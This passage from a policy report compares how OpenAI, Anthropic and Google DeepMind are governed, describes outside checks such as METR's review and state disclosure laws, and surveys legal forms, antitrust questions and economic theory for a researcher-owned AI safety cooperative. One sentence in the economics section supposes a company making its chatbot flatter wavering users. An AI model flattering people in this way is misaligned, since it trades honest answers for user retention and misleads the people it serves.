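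If OpenAI broke the memorandum, the attorney general could take it to court. This is an advantage over Anthropic's structure, because a public official can act without owning shares. But the attorney general has many other duties and may know little about what happens inside the company. Aprill observes that private companies have to disclose very little about how they govern themselves. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and a listing would bring more disclosure and more investors who expect a return.

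### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has none of these arrangements. Lévesque classes its ultimate parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet's shareholders elect its board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so they can decide board elections if they vote together.

Google's managers decide whether to release a model, and Alphabet's board could overrule them. No trust or foundation has an independent right to intervene. Google DeepMind states its mission of benefiting humanity on its website, but Alphabet's charter does not make that mission a duty, so nobody can sue to enforce it. A shareholder could sue if Alphabet misled investors about safety, but the complaint would be about investors' financial losses.

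In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks. The directors of an ordinary company can delay a product if they believe caution serves the company in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Alphabet can also pay for a delay with advertising revenue, which neither of the other two companies has on that scale. The founders hold slightly more than half of the general vote at both Alphabet and Anthropic, but only Anthropic's founders have to deal with a trust.

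### Checks from outside

Independent evaluators can find things that a company's own reports miss. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review in November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

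Anthropic's internal safeguards depend on its risk reports. If a report understates how fast the models are improving, the chief executive, directors and trustees may approve a plan based on wrong evidence. METR could correct the record, but it could not require Anthropic to act, and it had access only because Anthropic agreed to give it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate.

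Three American states have made some disclosure compulsory. Their laws place the heaviest duties on large developers of frontier models:

| Law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
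| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | From January 2027 |

California counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois also requires its audit only for large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster described that audit in July 2026 as the first that any state had required.

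A small cooperative would fall well below these thresholds. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is roughly all the initial funding Resolution is seeking. A cooperative that trained such a model while earning less than $500 million would still have some duties in California, including reporting incidents. One that only adapted somebody else's model would not normally come near 10²⁶ operations. A cooperative that wanted outside scrutiny would therefore have to write audits, publication and whistleblower protections into its own rules.

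The laws do not give the public control over the large companies either. They mainly require developers to describe their precautions and report failures, and do not give a regulator routine power to approve each release. In California and New York, only the state can enforce the disclosure duties, although California also lets employees sue over breaches of its whistleblower protections. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on Mowshowitz's revenue figure of $16.8 billion. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer would probably worry the company more than the fine.

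### Too little power, or too little accountability?

Lévesque (2026) argues in *Coming Soon*, a summary of her report, that special corporate forms do not by themselves make AI companies live up to their missions, because the safeguards cannot withstand financial pressure. She expects stock market listings to make this worse, but also to give campaigners new tools, such as shareholder activism and securities disclosure rules. The sudden publication of Anthropic's trust agreement supports her point about disclosure. Her main conclusion is harder to test, because nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved with ordinary charters.

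Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, made the opposite complaint in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, arguing that directors whose job is to protect a mission answer to nobody. His example was Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement left a separate board in charge of the brand's social mission, and Unilever could not simply replace its members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would continue the sales, and the board sued Unilever.

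The case supports Fried's point that an unelected mission board can pursue its own view of the public good. But it also supports Lévesque's argument, because the ice cream stayed on sale. The board was independent enough to start an expensive dispute but lacked the power to win it. Anthropic's trustees could end up in the same position, since they choose their own successors but may need the employees' support to keep a majority of the board.

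Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, which would mean relying less on governance structures that companies design for themselves. The requirement would stop a company from abolishing its committee when it became inconvenient. It would not settle who appoints the committee, and both of Fried and Lévesque's criticisms depend on that question.

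A cooperative would meet Fried's objection more directly, because its members could vote the directors out. But those members might be just as keen as investors to release a profitable model. The public would be no better represented than at the frontier labs unless the cooperative's rules gave the public seats, votes or a right to sue. None of the three labs has given the public any of these, as the comparison below shows.

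| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven, though one needs the consent of a committee or the staff; the founders control the vote for the other three | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; its founders have just over half the votes |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation | The trust, for its own four, with limits on removing one of them; the general shareholder vote, for the others | Alphabet's shareholders |
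| Who can stop a release? | The chief executive, or the Foundation's safety committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case rests on rivals' models being as risky | Google's managers, or Alphabet's board |
| Who can change the structure? | The Foundation and the company's board, within the terms of the memorandum | Several parties together; outside investors cannot outvote the founders | Alphabet's board and shareholders |
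| Who can sue if the mission is ignored? | Shareholders with 2%; the attorney general, over the memorandum and charitable assets | Shareholders with $2 million in shares, over the duty to balance; 10% holders, the company, the trustees or the founders' company, over the trust | Nobody, over the mission itself |

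## Legal forms open to a new cooperative: what the statutes allow

Founders of a research cooperative will probably have to adapt a legal form that lawmakers designed for other organizations, such as factories, shops, charities or family companies. The form they choose affects how the cooperative allocates votes, handles surplus and assets, and raises money, and whether it pays tax on its first grant.

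### Cooperatives of workers, users and funders

In a worker cooperative, the staff are the members and elect the board. US rules vary by state. California requires at least 51% of the workers to be members or candidates for membership. It also allows "community investors", who hold shares but can vote only on a merger, a sale of major assets, a reorganisation or a dissolution, and cannot propose any of these. A laboratory could use this rule to give a charitable funder a veto over a sale without giving it any say in the research.

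California law leaves the asset lock mostly to a cooperative's members. They can put some kinds of income into an indivisible reserve, which they may not share out, but if the cooperative closes they can divide anything outside it. French law is stricter: staff must hold at least 51% of a worker cooperative's capital and 65% of its votes, and if it dissolves, anything left after members get their capital back goes to another cooperative or a public-interest body.

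France also has a multi-stakeholder form, the *société coopérative d'intérêt collectif* (SCIC). It needs at least three classes of member, including the staff and the people who use its services. The third class might be funders, volunteers or a local council. Each member has one vote unless the rules divide the members into voting colleges, each holding between 10% and 50% of the votes. For example, a laboratory might give 50% to its staff, 30% to the hospitals that use its software and 20% to its funders. If all the staff wanted to release a model and everyone else objected, the vote would be tied and the proposal would fail.

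A SCIC must put 15% of its annual surplus into a legal reserve and at least half of the remainder into a second reserve. Members can never share out these reserves, which together take at least 57.5% of the surplus. To turn the SCIC into an ordinary company, members need the government's permission and must show that the firm's survival or development requires the change.

Quebec's solidarity cooperative is easier to set up because it needs only two classes of member, chosen from users, workers and supporters. Supporters are people or organisations with an economic, social or cultural interest in the cooperative's aims, and they can hold at most a third of the board seats. Members cannot divide the reserve, and on dissolution the remaining assets stay within the cooperative movement.

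These two forms come closest to giving outsiders a vote. But someone still has to choose which outsiders get one, and a hospital that uses a laboratory's software may care more about its price than about the risks to everyone else.

A 2003 EU regulation created the European Cooperative Society for cooperatives with members in several countries. Five or more people can form one if they live in at least two EU member states and raise €30,000 in capital. Investors who do not use its services may join, but can hold no more than 25% of the votes. The society can move its registered office to another EU country without dissolving. READ-COOP, the cooperative behind Transkribus, has this form. Its main weakness is that the regulation leaves many points to national law. For example, when a society is wound up, its remaining assets go by default to a body with similar aims, but the society's own rules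 can provide otherwise if its home country permits it.

### Societies, charities and trusts

A British community benefit society is a business that its members control but that must serve the wider community. Members normally have one vote each, however much they invest. An individual can invest up to £100,000 in withdrawable shares and later take that money out if the society can afford it. The society may pay modest interest on shares but may not distribute its surplus to members.

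A community benefit society can adopt a statutory asset lock, which its members can never remove, even by a unanimous vote. Without the lock, the members could turn the society into an ordinary company if at least half of them voted and three-quarters of those voting were in favour. A locked society can pass its assets only to bodies with similar restrictions, such as charities. The Financial Conduct Authority, which registers societies, can take action if one breaks the lock.

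The lock makes a sale unprofitable for members but does not forbid it. A laboratory could still sell a model to a technology company at full price and spend the money on its community purpose. If the founders want to keep the model from certain buyers, they need a separate rule about sales.

A US nonprofit can have voting members too, although most do not. California gives these members the right to elect directors and to vote on a merger or the sale of substantially all the assets. Staff can be members and could therefore elect the whole board, but no more than 49% of a Californian charity's directors may be people it has recently paid, or their close relatives. Delaware has no such limit.

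A nonprofit that qualifies as a charity under federal tax law pays no tax on grants, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. The state attorney general can enforce the usual limits on a nonprofit's surplus and assets, and in California a member can too. Despite these limits, the charity can set up a commercial subsidiary and sell shares in it, as OpenAI did, so a cooperative would need to require a members' vote on that too.

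Fiscal sponsorship is a quicker way to start. An existing charity takes in the project, employs its staff and receives its grants, usually for 5–10% of the money. Setting this up can take a few weeks, whereas a new charity may wait months for the tax authority's decision. The sponsor's board must keep legal control of the funds, so staff votes are only advisory. The project also depends on the sponsor's survival. When the Open Collective Foundation, a large American sponsor, decided in 2024 to close, hundreds of projects had to find another host within months.

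A purpose trust, by contrast, takes time to set up but is hard to undo. The trust holds voting control of a company to serve a purpose rather than a person. Investors can buy non-voting shares, but nobody can buy control unless the trustees sell it. The clothing company Patagonia adopted this structure in 2022. One trust holds all the voting shares, which are 2% of the total, and a nonprofit holds the other 98% and receives the dividends.

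Because a purpose cannot sue, somebody else has to enforce the trust. Oregon's law requires a committee of at least three people to direct the trust and a separate enforcer who can take them to court. Staff have no votes unless the trust deed provides them, for example by letting employees elect the committee. With such a provision, the structure would meet this report's definition of a research cooperative in substance, though legally it would be a company.

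### Consortia and treaty bodies

The members can also be organisations. In a research consortium, several companies or universities fund work that they all use, and usually appoint the board together. Their contract sets where the surplus and assets go. The best-known example is SEMATECH, which pooled research by American chipmakers.

Competitors who work together risk breaking antitrust law, so the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives them some protection. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them can recover only the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

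This protection covers research the members do together. It generally does not cover agreements to restrict the research each does separately or the products each sells. For example, frontier labs could use the Act to fund a shared programme on detecting deception in AI models, but not to agree that none of them will train a larger model next year.

CERN's members are states. Twelve signed its founding convention in July 1953, and it came into force 15 months later. Each state has one vote in the governing council but contributes according to its national income. The convention bars CERN from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. State contributions let CERN raise more than $1 billion a year without shareholders or customers, which no other legal form in this section has achieved for research.

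The CERN model has drawbacks for AI. CERN's scientists do not elect its council, so it is a cooperative of states rather than researchers. Its publication rule suits particle physics but could be dangerous for a laboratory that discovered how to make a model more capable or remove its safeguards. CERN also has no asset lock, so if it dissolved, the member states would share any surplus in proportion to what they had paid. Researchers cannot create such a body themselves, but they could ask governments to do so.

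### A mutual insurer for the frontier labs

A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who pay premiums into a common pool. They normally elect its board, and any surplus stays in the reserves or returns to them as dividends or lower premiums. Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a Lawfare article written with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. The article argues that ordinary lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases settle without an expert investigation.

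Mutual insurance is attractive because it would give each company a financial reason to watch the others. If three labs shared losses equally and one caused $600 million of damage, the other two would pay $200 million each. They would want to know beforehand whether that lab was cutting corners, and they could probably tell because they build similar systems. American nuclear operators already insure their plants through a mutual that requires them to belong to the industry's safety institute.

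The incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. Three companies cannot pool enough money to cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt all of them, so the worst risks would have little effect on premiums. The members might also prefer lenient standards if strict ones delayed all their products. The victims of an accident would not be members, so the insurer would represent only the people who create the risk.

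### The standards body and the antitrust objection

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a different joint body in late 2026. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July that an American organisation should test the most powerful AI systems before release, with most of its funding likely to come from the industry. The companies modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves.

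Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies then decided to set up the authority (SAFA) on their own and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors.

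李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, reports that the working group had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself. The group did not expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Those developers might then have to follow rules they had not helped write.

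The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency must approve FINRA's rules. Stan reports that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. If membership were voluntary, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

Critics also fear that the largest companies would use safety standards to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. In a precedent from the 1970s, a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a letter implying that a small firm's boiler safety device was dangerous. An executive of a rival firm had helped draft the letter, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under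 antitrust law.

The American Act that protects research ventures has also covered standards bodies since 2004, if they are open, balance different interests and provide due process and appeals. It protects the body itself but not the companies taking part. SAFA would have trouble qualifying if its three founders controlled both membership and standards.

A joint slowdown is legally much riskier than common standards, and the two proposals became linked in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slowdown. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, giving his personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. Within a week, a lawsuit accused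 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already illegally agreed to slow down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", and Law360 ran the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

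Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. One expert thought a standards organisation might work under existing law. Another doubted that courts could accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. If that is right, an agreement to delay new models could be illegal even if it made everyone safer.

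By early December 2026 the companies did not appear to have launched SAFA, and the government was moving into the same area. On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers will probably have to hire them before SAFA can certify any auditors. Three proposals in Congress would go further and create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

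A cooperative of individual researchers would avoid most of the antitrust problem because it is one organisation, so a vote by its members to stop training a model would not be an agreement between competitors. Rival companies would not avoid the problem by calling their group a cooperative. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against Topco, a cooperative of supermarket chains, because its members had agreed not to sell its products in one another's territories.

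### Thirty researchers in three countries

Suppose thirty researchers want to start an alignment laboratory. Twelve live in Britain, ten in France and eight in the United States. An American private foundation offers $6 million for the first year, and a cloud company offers free computing. The researchers want to receive the grant tax-free, elect the board and prevent the laboratory from being sold later. They cannot form a European Cooperative Society, because the only EU country they live in is France.

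An American worker cooperative would give them votes but might cost them a large part of the grant, because the tax authority would usually treat the money as income. A US business can deduct the cost of domestic research at once, but must spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years, starting with half a year's share in the first. If the laboratory spent a $6 million grant in one year, with $2 million going to research in the United States and $4 million to research abroad, it could deduct about $2.13 million that year. It would owe 21% of the remaining $3.87 million, or roughly $810,000, with none of the grant left to pay it. A company under a purpose trust would have the same tax problem, but would offer better protection against a sale.

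A French SCIC would probably pay less tax, since it could deduct most of its spending immediately and any surplus it put into locked reserves. But it would have to recruit users as members, and the foundation would have to monitor a grant to a body that is not a charity.

A US charity with voting members fits best. It would pay no tax on the grant, all thirty researchers could vote, and no individual could keep the proceeds of a sale. The bylaws could also make a sale difficult by requiring approval from three-quarters of all members, so that any eight of the thirty could block it. Changing that bylaw would have to require the same approval. The federal application costs $600, and the legal work would cost much more.

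Relying on one foundation could also put the laboratory's tax status at risk. To keep the more favourable status of a "public charity", it would normally need a third of its support over five years to come from the public, and a private foundation's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. If the laboratory raised $9 million in that time, it would need $3 million of public support, but only $180,000 of the $6 million grant would count. Charities that fall short can use a more lenient test, but the researchers should start looking for other donors in the first year.

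A British community benefit society with charitable status is the main alternative. It would offer similar tax treatment and give each member one vote. Charity law would protect its assets in place of the statutory asset lock, which is available only to societies that are not charities. British charities generally cannot pay their trustees without specific authority, so most of the board would probably have to come from outside the staff. The American foundation would need either to establish that the society was equivalent to a US charity or to monitor its spending.

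If the grant had to start next month, the researchers could use a fiscal sponsor and move to their own charity later. The sponsor's fee on $6 million would be $300,000–600,000, and the researchers' votes would not bind anyone in the meantime. They should agree with the sponsor in advance that it will transfer the remaining money, the code and the models when they leave.

None of these forms solves the problem of employing people in three countries. The US charity could pay specialist firms to act as the legal employer of its 22 researchers abroad. At $600 a month each, that would cost about $158,000 a year. The bylaws would then have to define membership by who does the research, because giving votes only to the charity's own employees would exclude most of the laboratory. The free computing needs a written agreement with a long notice period and no vote for the cloud company that donates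 it, since the company could otherwise influence the research by threatening to withdraw the donation.

### The forms compared

| Form | Who votes? | How can money come in? | What happens to surplus? | What happens on sale or dissolution? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative | Staff, one vote each | Members' capital, loans, limited outside shares | Reserves, or staff by work done | Locked in France; partly up to members in California | Members, through the courts |
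| French SCIC | Staff, users and at least one other class | Shares, loans, public money | At least 57.5% to locked reserves | Assets go to a cooperative or public-interest body | Members, cooperative auditors, government |
| Quebec solidarity cooperative | At least two of users, workers and supporters | Shares, loans, grants | Reserve, or members by use or work | Assets stay in the cooperative movement | Members, the Quebec government |
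| European Cooperative Society | Members; investors have at most 25% | Shares, including investors' shares | Reserve, then as members decide | Similar body by default; national law may allow otherwise | National courts and authorities |
| Community benefit society | Members, normally one vote each | Withdrawable shares, loans, grants | Community purpose | Similar body, if locked or charitable | Financial Conduct Authority |
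| US charity with voting members | Members, who can be the staff | Grants, gifts, loans, fees | Charitable purpose | Another charity or public purpose | Attorney general, tax authority, sometimes members |
| Fiscal sponsorship | The sponsor's board | Grants and gifts through the sponsor | Stays with the sponsor for the project | Project can move to another charity | Attorney general, tax authority |
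| Company under a purpose trust | Trustees; staff if the deed provides | Non-voting shares, loans | As the trust and company rules provide | Trustees can refuse a sale | The trust's enforcer |
| Research consortium | Member organisations, by contract | Members' fees, public grants | As the contract provides | As the contract provides | Members; antitrust agencies |
| Treaty body such as CERN | States, one vote each | Contributions by national income | Stays in the organisation | States share what is left | The member states |
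| Mutual insurer (proposed) | Normally the insured companies | Premiums | Reserves, dividends or lower premiums | Normally the policyholders, under state law | State insurance regulators |
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | Probably industry | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

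## What economic theory predicts about member ownership

An organisation's legal form determines who may vote. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how those people vote when they have money at stake, mostly with farms, factories and professional firms in mind. Their models need some adjustment for a laboratory whose members may want interesting work or a safer world as well as a good income.

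### Who ends up owning a firm

A firm's owners nearly always also deal with it in another way, for example by lending it money, working for it or buying from it. Hansmann argues that this is because dealing with someone else's firm can be expensive. Early in the twentieth century, farmers could not easily judge the quality of fertiliser, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them, so farmers formed cooperatives to make and sell their own.

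Ownership has costs as well, because owners have to supervise managers, bear losses and reach decisions together. Hansmann's theory is that ownership tends to go to the group for which the total of all these costs is lowest. If a firm deals with n groups and group j owns it, the total is

Gⱼ + D₁ⱼ + D₂ⱼ + … + Dₙⱼ

where Gⱼ is the cost of governing the firm and each D is the cost of dealing with one of the groups. The figures below are for an imaginary technology company that needs a lot of capital.

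| Yearly cost | Staff own it | Investors own it | Customers own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing the firm | $3m | $1m | $6m |
| Dealing with staff | $0 | $2m | $2m |
| Dealing with investors | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| Dealing with customers | $1m | $2m | $0 |
| **Total** | **$9m** | **$5m** | **$13m** |

Investors are the cheapest owners here, mainly because people are reluctant to finance a company they don't control. If the company needed as little capital as a law firm, the cost of dealing with investors might fall from $5 million to $0.5 million. Staff ownership would then cost $4.5 million and be the cheapest. Hansmann suggests that investment banks, which their senior employees used to own, may have moved to investor ownership partly because their capital needs grew. A lab that trains frontier models resembles the company in the table, while a group of mathematicians studying alignment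 on paper is more like the law firm.

Sometimes the people who most need protection from an organisation can't realistically own it. A donor who pays Oxfam to feed famine victims cannot see how much food her money bought, and Oxfam's donors are too scattered to supervise it. Hansmann argues that a nonprofit suits such cases, because managers who are barred from keeping the surplus have less reason to cheat donors. He gives cancer research as another example, since a donor may be able to read the results but can't tell whether her gift added to them.

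AI safety research is a more extreme case. A reliable way to detect deception in AI models would benefit almost everyone, including people not yet born, but most of them will never pay for the research and could not check it. Foundations pay instead, and even the experts they may hire can find it hard to tell a promising approach that failed from a poor one. Hansmann's theory therefore favours a nonprofit over a cooperative that shares out its surplus.

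There may still be good reason to give staff a vote. Hansmann thinks employees may need ownership for protection when they have acquired skills useful mainly to one employer. A researcher who accepts a low salary because she believes in a laboratory's mission is vulnerable in a similar way, since a new board could change the mission after she joins. If the laboratory were a charity and she were a voting member, she could help remove that board without receiving a share of the surplus.

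The drawback of the nonprofit form is that managers are under less pressure to do the work well. Their motivation has to come from pride, professionalism and belief in the cause, and they gain nothing by selling or closing an organisation that is no longer useful. Hansmann's example is the American nonprofit savings bank, which remained common long after regulation and deposit insurance had made ordinary banks safe. A safety laboratory could likewise survive for decades on an endowment without discovering anything, so its survival would be poor evidence of its value.

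### When members disagree

Hansmann thinks the difficulty of making decisions together affects who owns firms more than weak supervision of managers does. When a firm has more than a few owners, they almost always want much the same thing. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread the risk. Many leading law firms used to share profits among partners strictly by age, which removed a financial reason to work hard but also a reason to quarrel.

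Hart and Moore (1998) model this difficulty for a cooperative of customers in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*. If the members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one. If they don't, a majority vote follows the preferences of the median member, who may want something quite different from the average member.

Suppose 51 theorists and 49 experimentalists vote on buying more computing time, which would cost each of the 100 members $20,000. Each experimentalist would gain $60,000 and the theorists would gain nothing. The purchase would produce $2.94 million of benefits for $2 million, but it loses by 51 votes to 49. The experimentalists could offer to pay for it themselves, but such bargains are harder to arrange in larger groups where the gains are less obvious.

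In Hart and Moore's model, an outside owner makes a different mistake by serving the customer who is about to leave rather than the average customer. A company might make its chatbot flatter people because flattery keeps wavering users from switching, even if most users would prefer honest answers. A cooperative whose users agreed that they wanted honest answers would do better.

Competition weakens the case for cooperatives. In Hart and Moore's model, an outside owner makes the best decision under perfect competition, while cooperative members may use any cost advantage to shield themselves from competition. Their earlier paper, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), found that cooperatives become relatively less efficient as competition increases and as members' interests become more skewed. A user cooperative would be poorly placed on both counts if it sold a general chatbot, but much better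 placed if it served a few hundred archives with similar needs and had no close rival.

These arguments pose a problem for multi-stakeholder cooperatives, which deliberately give votes to people with different interests. Staff may want higher pay, users lower prices and funders more published research. Hansmann notes that firms with two or three owners often combine different interests, apparently because a group that small can negotiate. A small board with one or two representatives from each class of member might therefore work better than a general meeting of several hundred members, although he offers no direct evidence for this.

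Members who agree about policy may still find it hard to discipline one another. American hardware shops often own the franchise company that supplies them, but fast-food outlets rarely own theirs. Hansmann's explanation is that one dirty restaurant damages the whole chain, so the chain must be ready to expel it, and co-owners are bad at expelling one another. A laboratory where one careless researcher could leak a dangerous model is more like the fast-food chain.

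### Why members might turn away a good recruit

The best-known prediction about worker cooperatives concerns how many people they admit. Putterman (2006), in *Labor-Managed Firms*, traces it to a model that the economist Benjamin Ward published in 1958. Ward assumed that the members share net revenue equally and want the highest possible income per head:

y = (R − F) / L

where R is revenue, F is fixed cost and L is the number of members.

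A laboratory with revenue of $50 million, fixed costs of $10 million and 100 members pays each member $400,000. A researcher who earns $200,000 elsewhere applies to join and would add $300,000 to revenue. An investor-owned firm would hire her at slightly above her present salary and keep most of the difference. In the cooperative, she would get an equal share, and income per head would fall to $40.3 million divided by 101, or about $399,000. The existing members would each lose almost $1,000, so they turn her away even though she would be more productive there than in her present job.

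More strangely, in this model higher demand can lead members to prefer a smaller cooperative, and higher fixed costs can lead them to prefer a larger one. Suppose the last person admitted adds exactly $400,000, the same as income per head, so the others are indifferent to keeping her. If higher demand then raises all the laboratory's revenue by 10%, income per head rises by 12.5%, to $450,000, because the fixed cost has not changed. The last member now adds only $440,000, so the others would be better off without her. If instead a larger computing bill raised fixed costs to $25 million on the original revenue, income per head would fall to $250,000, and the members would gain by admitting the recruit who adds $300,000.

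Few economists now expect real cooperatives to expel members when business is good. According to *On some alleged 'problems'* (2018), the prediction that they would depends on assuming that a majority can dismiss other members without cause. Putterman adds that members may hesitate to vote for expulsions if they could be next, and that they can meet higher demand by working longer hours. He reports that researchers have found no evidence of cooperatives cutting output when prices rise. Reluctance to admit new members is more plausible, since it doesn't require anyone to vote against a colleague.

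The cooperative could instead hire the recruit as an employee without making her a member. At a salary of $200,000, she would raise every member's income by $1,000. But members would have the same incentive to hire an employee each time a member retired, and a cooperative that always did so would end up with a single member who owned everything. California limits this by setting a membership minimum for worker cooperatives. A cooperative could also give newcomers a smaller share of income at first, if its members could agree on how much each person's work was worth.

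A charity that pays fixed salaries avoids most of the problem, because nobody's pay falls when a colleague joins. Its researchers may still have to share a scarce resource, such as computing time. If 100 of them share $20 million of computing time, hiring one more reduces each person's share from $200,000 to about $198,000. They might accept that reduction for a brilliant colleague but not for a merely good one.

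Sharing income could also affect how hard members work. If 100 members split income equally and one brings in an extra $100,000, her share is only $1,000. Jaroslav Vanek, another early theorist of worker-managed firms, expected profit-sharing to motivate people better than a fixed wage. Members also have a reason to complain when a colleague is lazy, because it lowers their income too. Putterman considers the theory inconclusive, but reports that profit-sharing has often improved effort in practice.

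### Projects that outlast their members

A member's income from a cooperative normally stops when she leaves, which may make her vote against long-term investments. Suppose a cooperative's 100 members are deciding whether to spend $10 million of this year's income on a new research tool. It would bring in $3 million a year from year 3 to year 10, or $24 million in total. Each member gives up $100,000 now. A member who stays for all ten years gets back $240,000. One who leaves after year 5 gets back her share of $9 million, which is $90,000, so she votes no.

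If 51 members expect to leave by then, the laboratory rejects a project that would return more than twice its cost. Discounting at 5% a year makes little difference, since the returns would still be worth about $17.6 million today. Shareholders have less of a conflict, because one who sells after year 5 can expect a price that reflects the $15 million still to come.

Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich described this horizon problem in 1970, with Yugoslavia in mind. Yugoslav workers elected the councils that governed their firms and had a right to current revenue, but the buildings and machines legally belonged to society. Furubotn and Pejovich thought investment would have collapsed if the authorities had not pressured managers and encouraged state banks to lend cheaply, which contributed to inflation.

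Putterman points out that the problem comes from members losing all claim to their investment when they leave, not from workers' control itself. A cooperative can keep an account of what each member has contributed and pay it out when she leaves. In the example, a member who got her $100,000 back after year 5 would have received $190,000 in total and would vote yes. The laboratory would then need cash whenever members left, and might have to find $2 million at once if 20 of them joined a rival. Members could instead sell their places to newcomers at a price reflecting future income. Putterman notes that such markets are rare and work imperfectly. In a laboratory, they would also favour wealthier applicants over more capable ones.

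Unlike the return from a machine, much of the return from a published safety method never reaches the laboratory, so members who cared only about income would not fund it however long they intended to stay. But researchers can take the credit for a discovery with them when they leave, which gives them a reason to support projects with little commercial value, as long as the results are likely to appear before they go. Members would still be reluctant to vote for a ten-year programme with nothing to publish until the end.

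### Voting to sell the laboratory

Members have more to gain personally from a sale than from any other decision. Suppose a technology company offers $2 billion for the laboratory. Without an asset lock, each of the 100 members would receive $20 million, or 50 years' income at $400,000 a year. If the laboratory had an asset lock, they would receive nothing and lose their votes.

Kelsey and Milne (2010), in *Takeovers and Cooperatives*, examine whether a cooperative's members would accept a takeover offer too readily. Joseph Farrell had earlier argued that they would, because each member sees that her own decision is unlikely to affect the outcome and takes the money. Kelsey and Milne reply that the same reasoning could lead her to refuse. If the takeover is going to succeed anyway, she can keep her share and benefit when the new owner raises profits.

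They conclude that a takeover can succeed only if

π₁ − π₀ > dₘ

where π₀ is the value of a member's share now, π₁ is its value under the new owner, and dₘ is what the median member would lose when the cooperative ended. In their model the loss is a low price for the cooperative's product. For researchers it might be control over their own work.

Suppose each share is worth $15 million now and would be worth $20 million under the buyer. Sixty members value their independence at $3 million each, and the other 40 value it at $15 million each. The median valuation is $3 million, less than the $5 million gain per share, so the takeover can succeed. Yet the members together would gain $500 million and lose independence they value at $780 million. Kelsey and Milne assume that members can trade their shares, which most cooperatives do not allow. In a direct vote on the sale, a simple majority rule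 would give the same result, while a three-quarters requirement would let the 40 block it.

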